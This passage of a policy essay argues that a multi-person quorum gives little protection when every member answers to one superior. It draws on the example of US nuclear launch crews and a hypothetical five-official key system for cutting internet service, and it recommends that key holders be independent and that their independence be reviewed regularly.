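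A quorum within a single chain of command gives much weaker protection than its size implies. American launch crews need at least two people, which guards against one officer acting alone. But the crews' task is to check that an order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise, so they do not limit the president, who has "unfettered authority" to order the use of nuclear weapons (Blair, 2020, *Loose cannons*). No Cabinet member can curb that authority either (Jacobson, 2018, *Q&A*).

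The same is true if all five officials work for one minister who can dismiss them. Their votes still protect against a stolen key or a mistake by one official. But if the minister wants to disconnect an opposition party's offices, the quorum is effectively one. To limit the minister's power, at least three officials must be outside the minister's control and able to refuse without losing their jobs, so that the other two cannot approve anything alone.

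This independence can disappear even if the list of names, the threshold and the software stay the same. If the government takes over the internet providers, or if two agencies with two seats each merge, one institution holds four of the five keys and can approve any cut. At least once a year and after every reorganisation, the officials should therefore review who employs each key holder.
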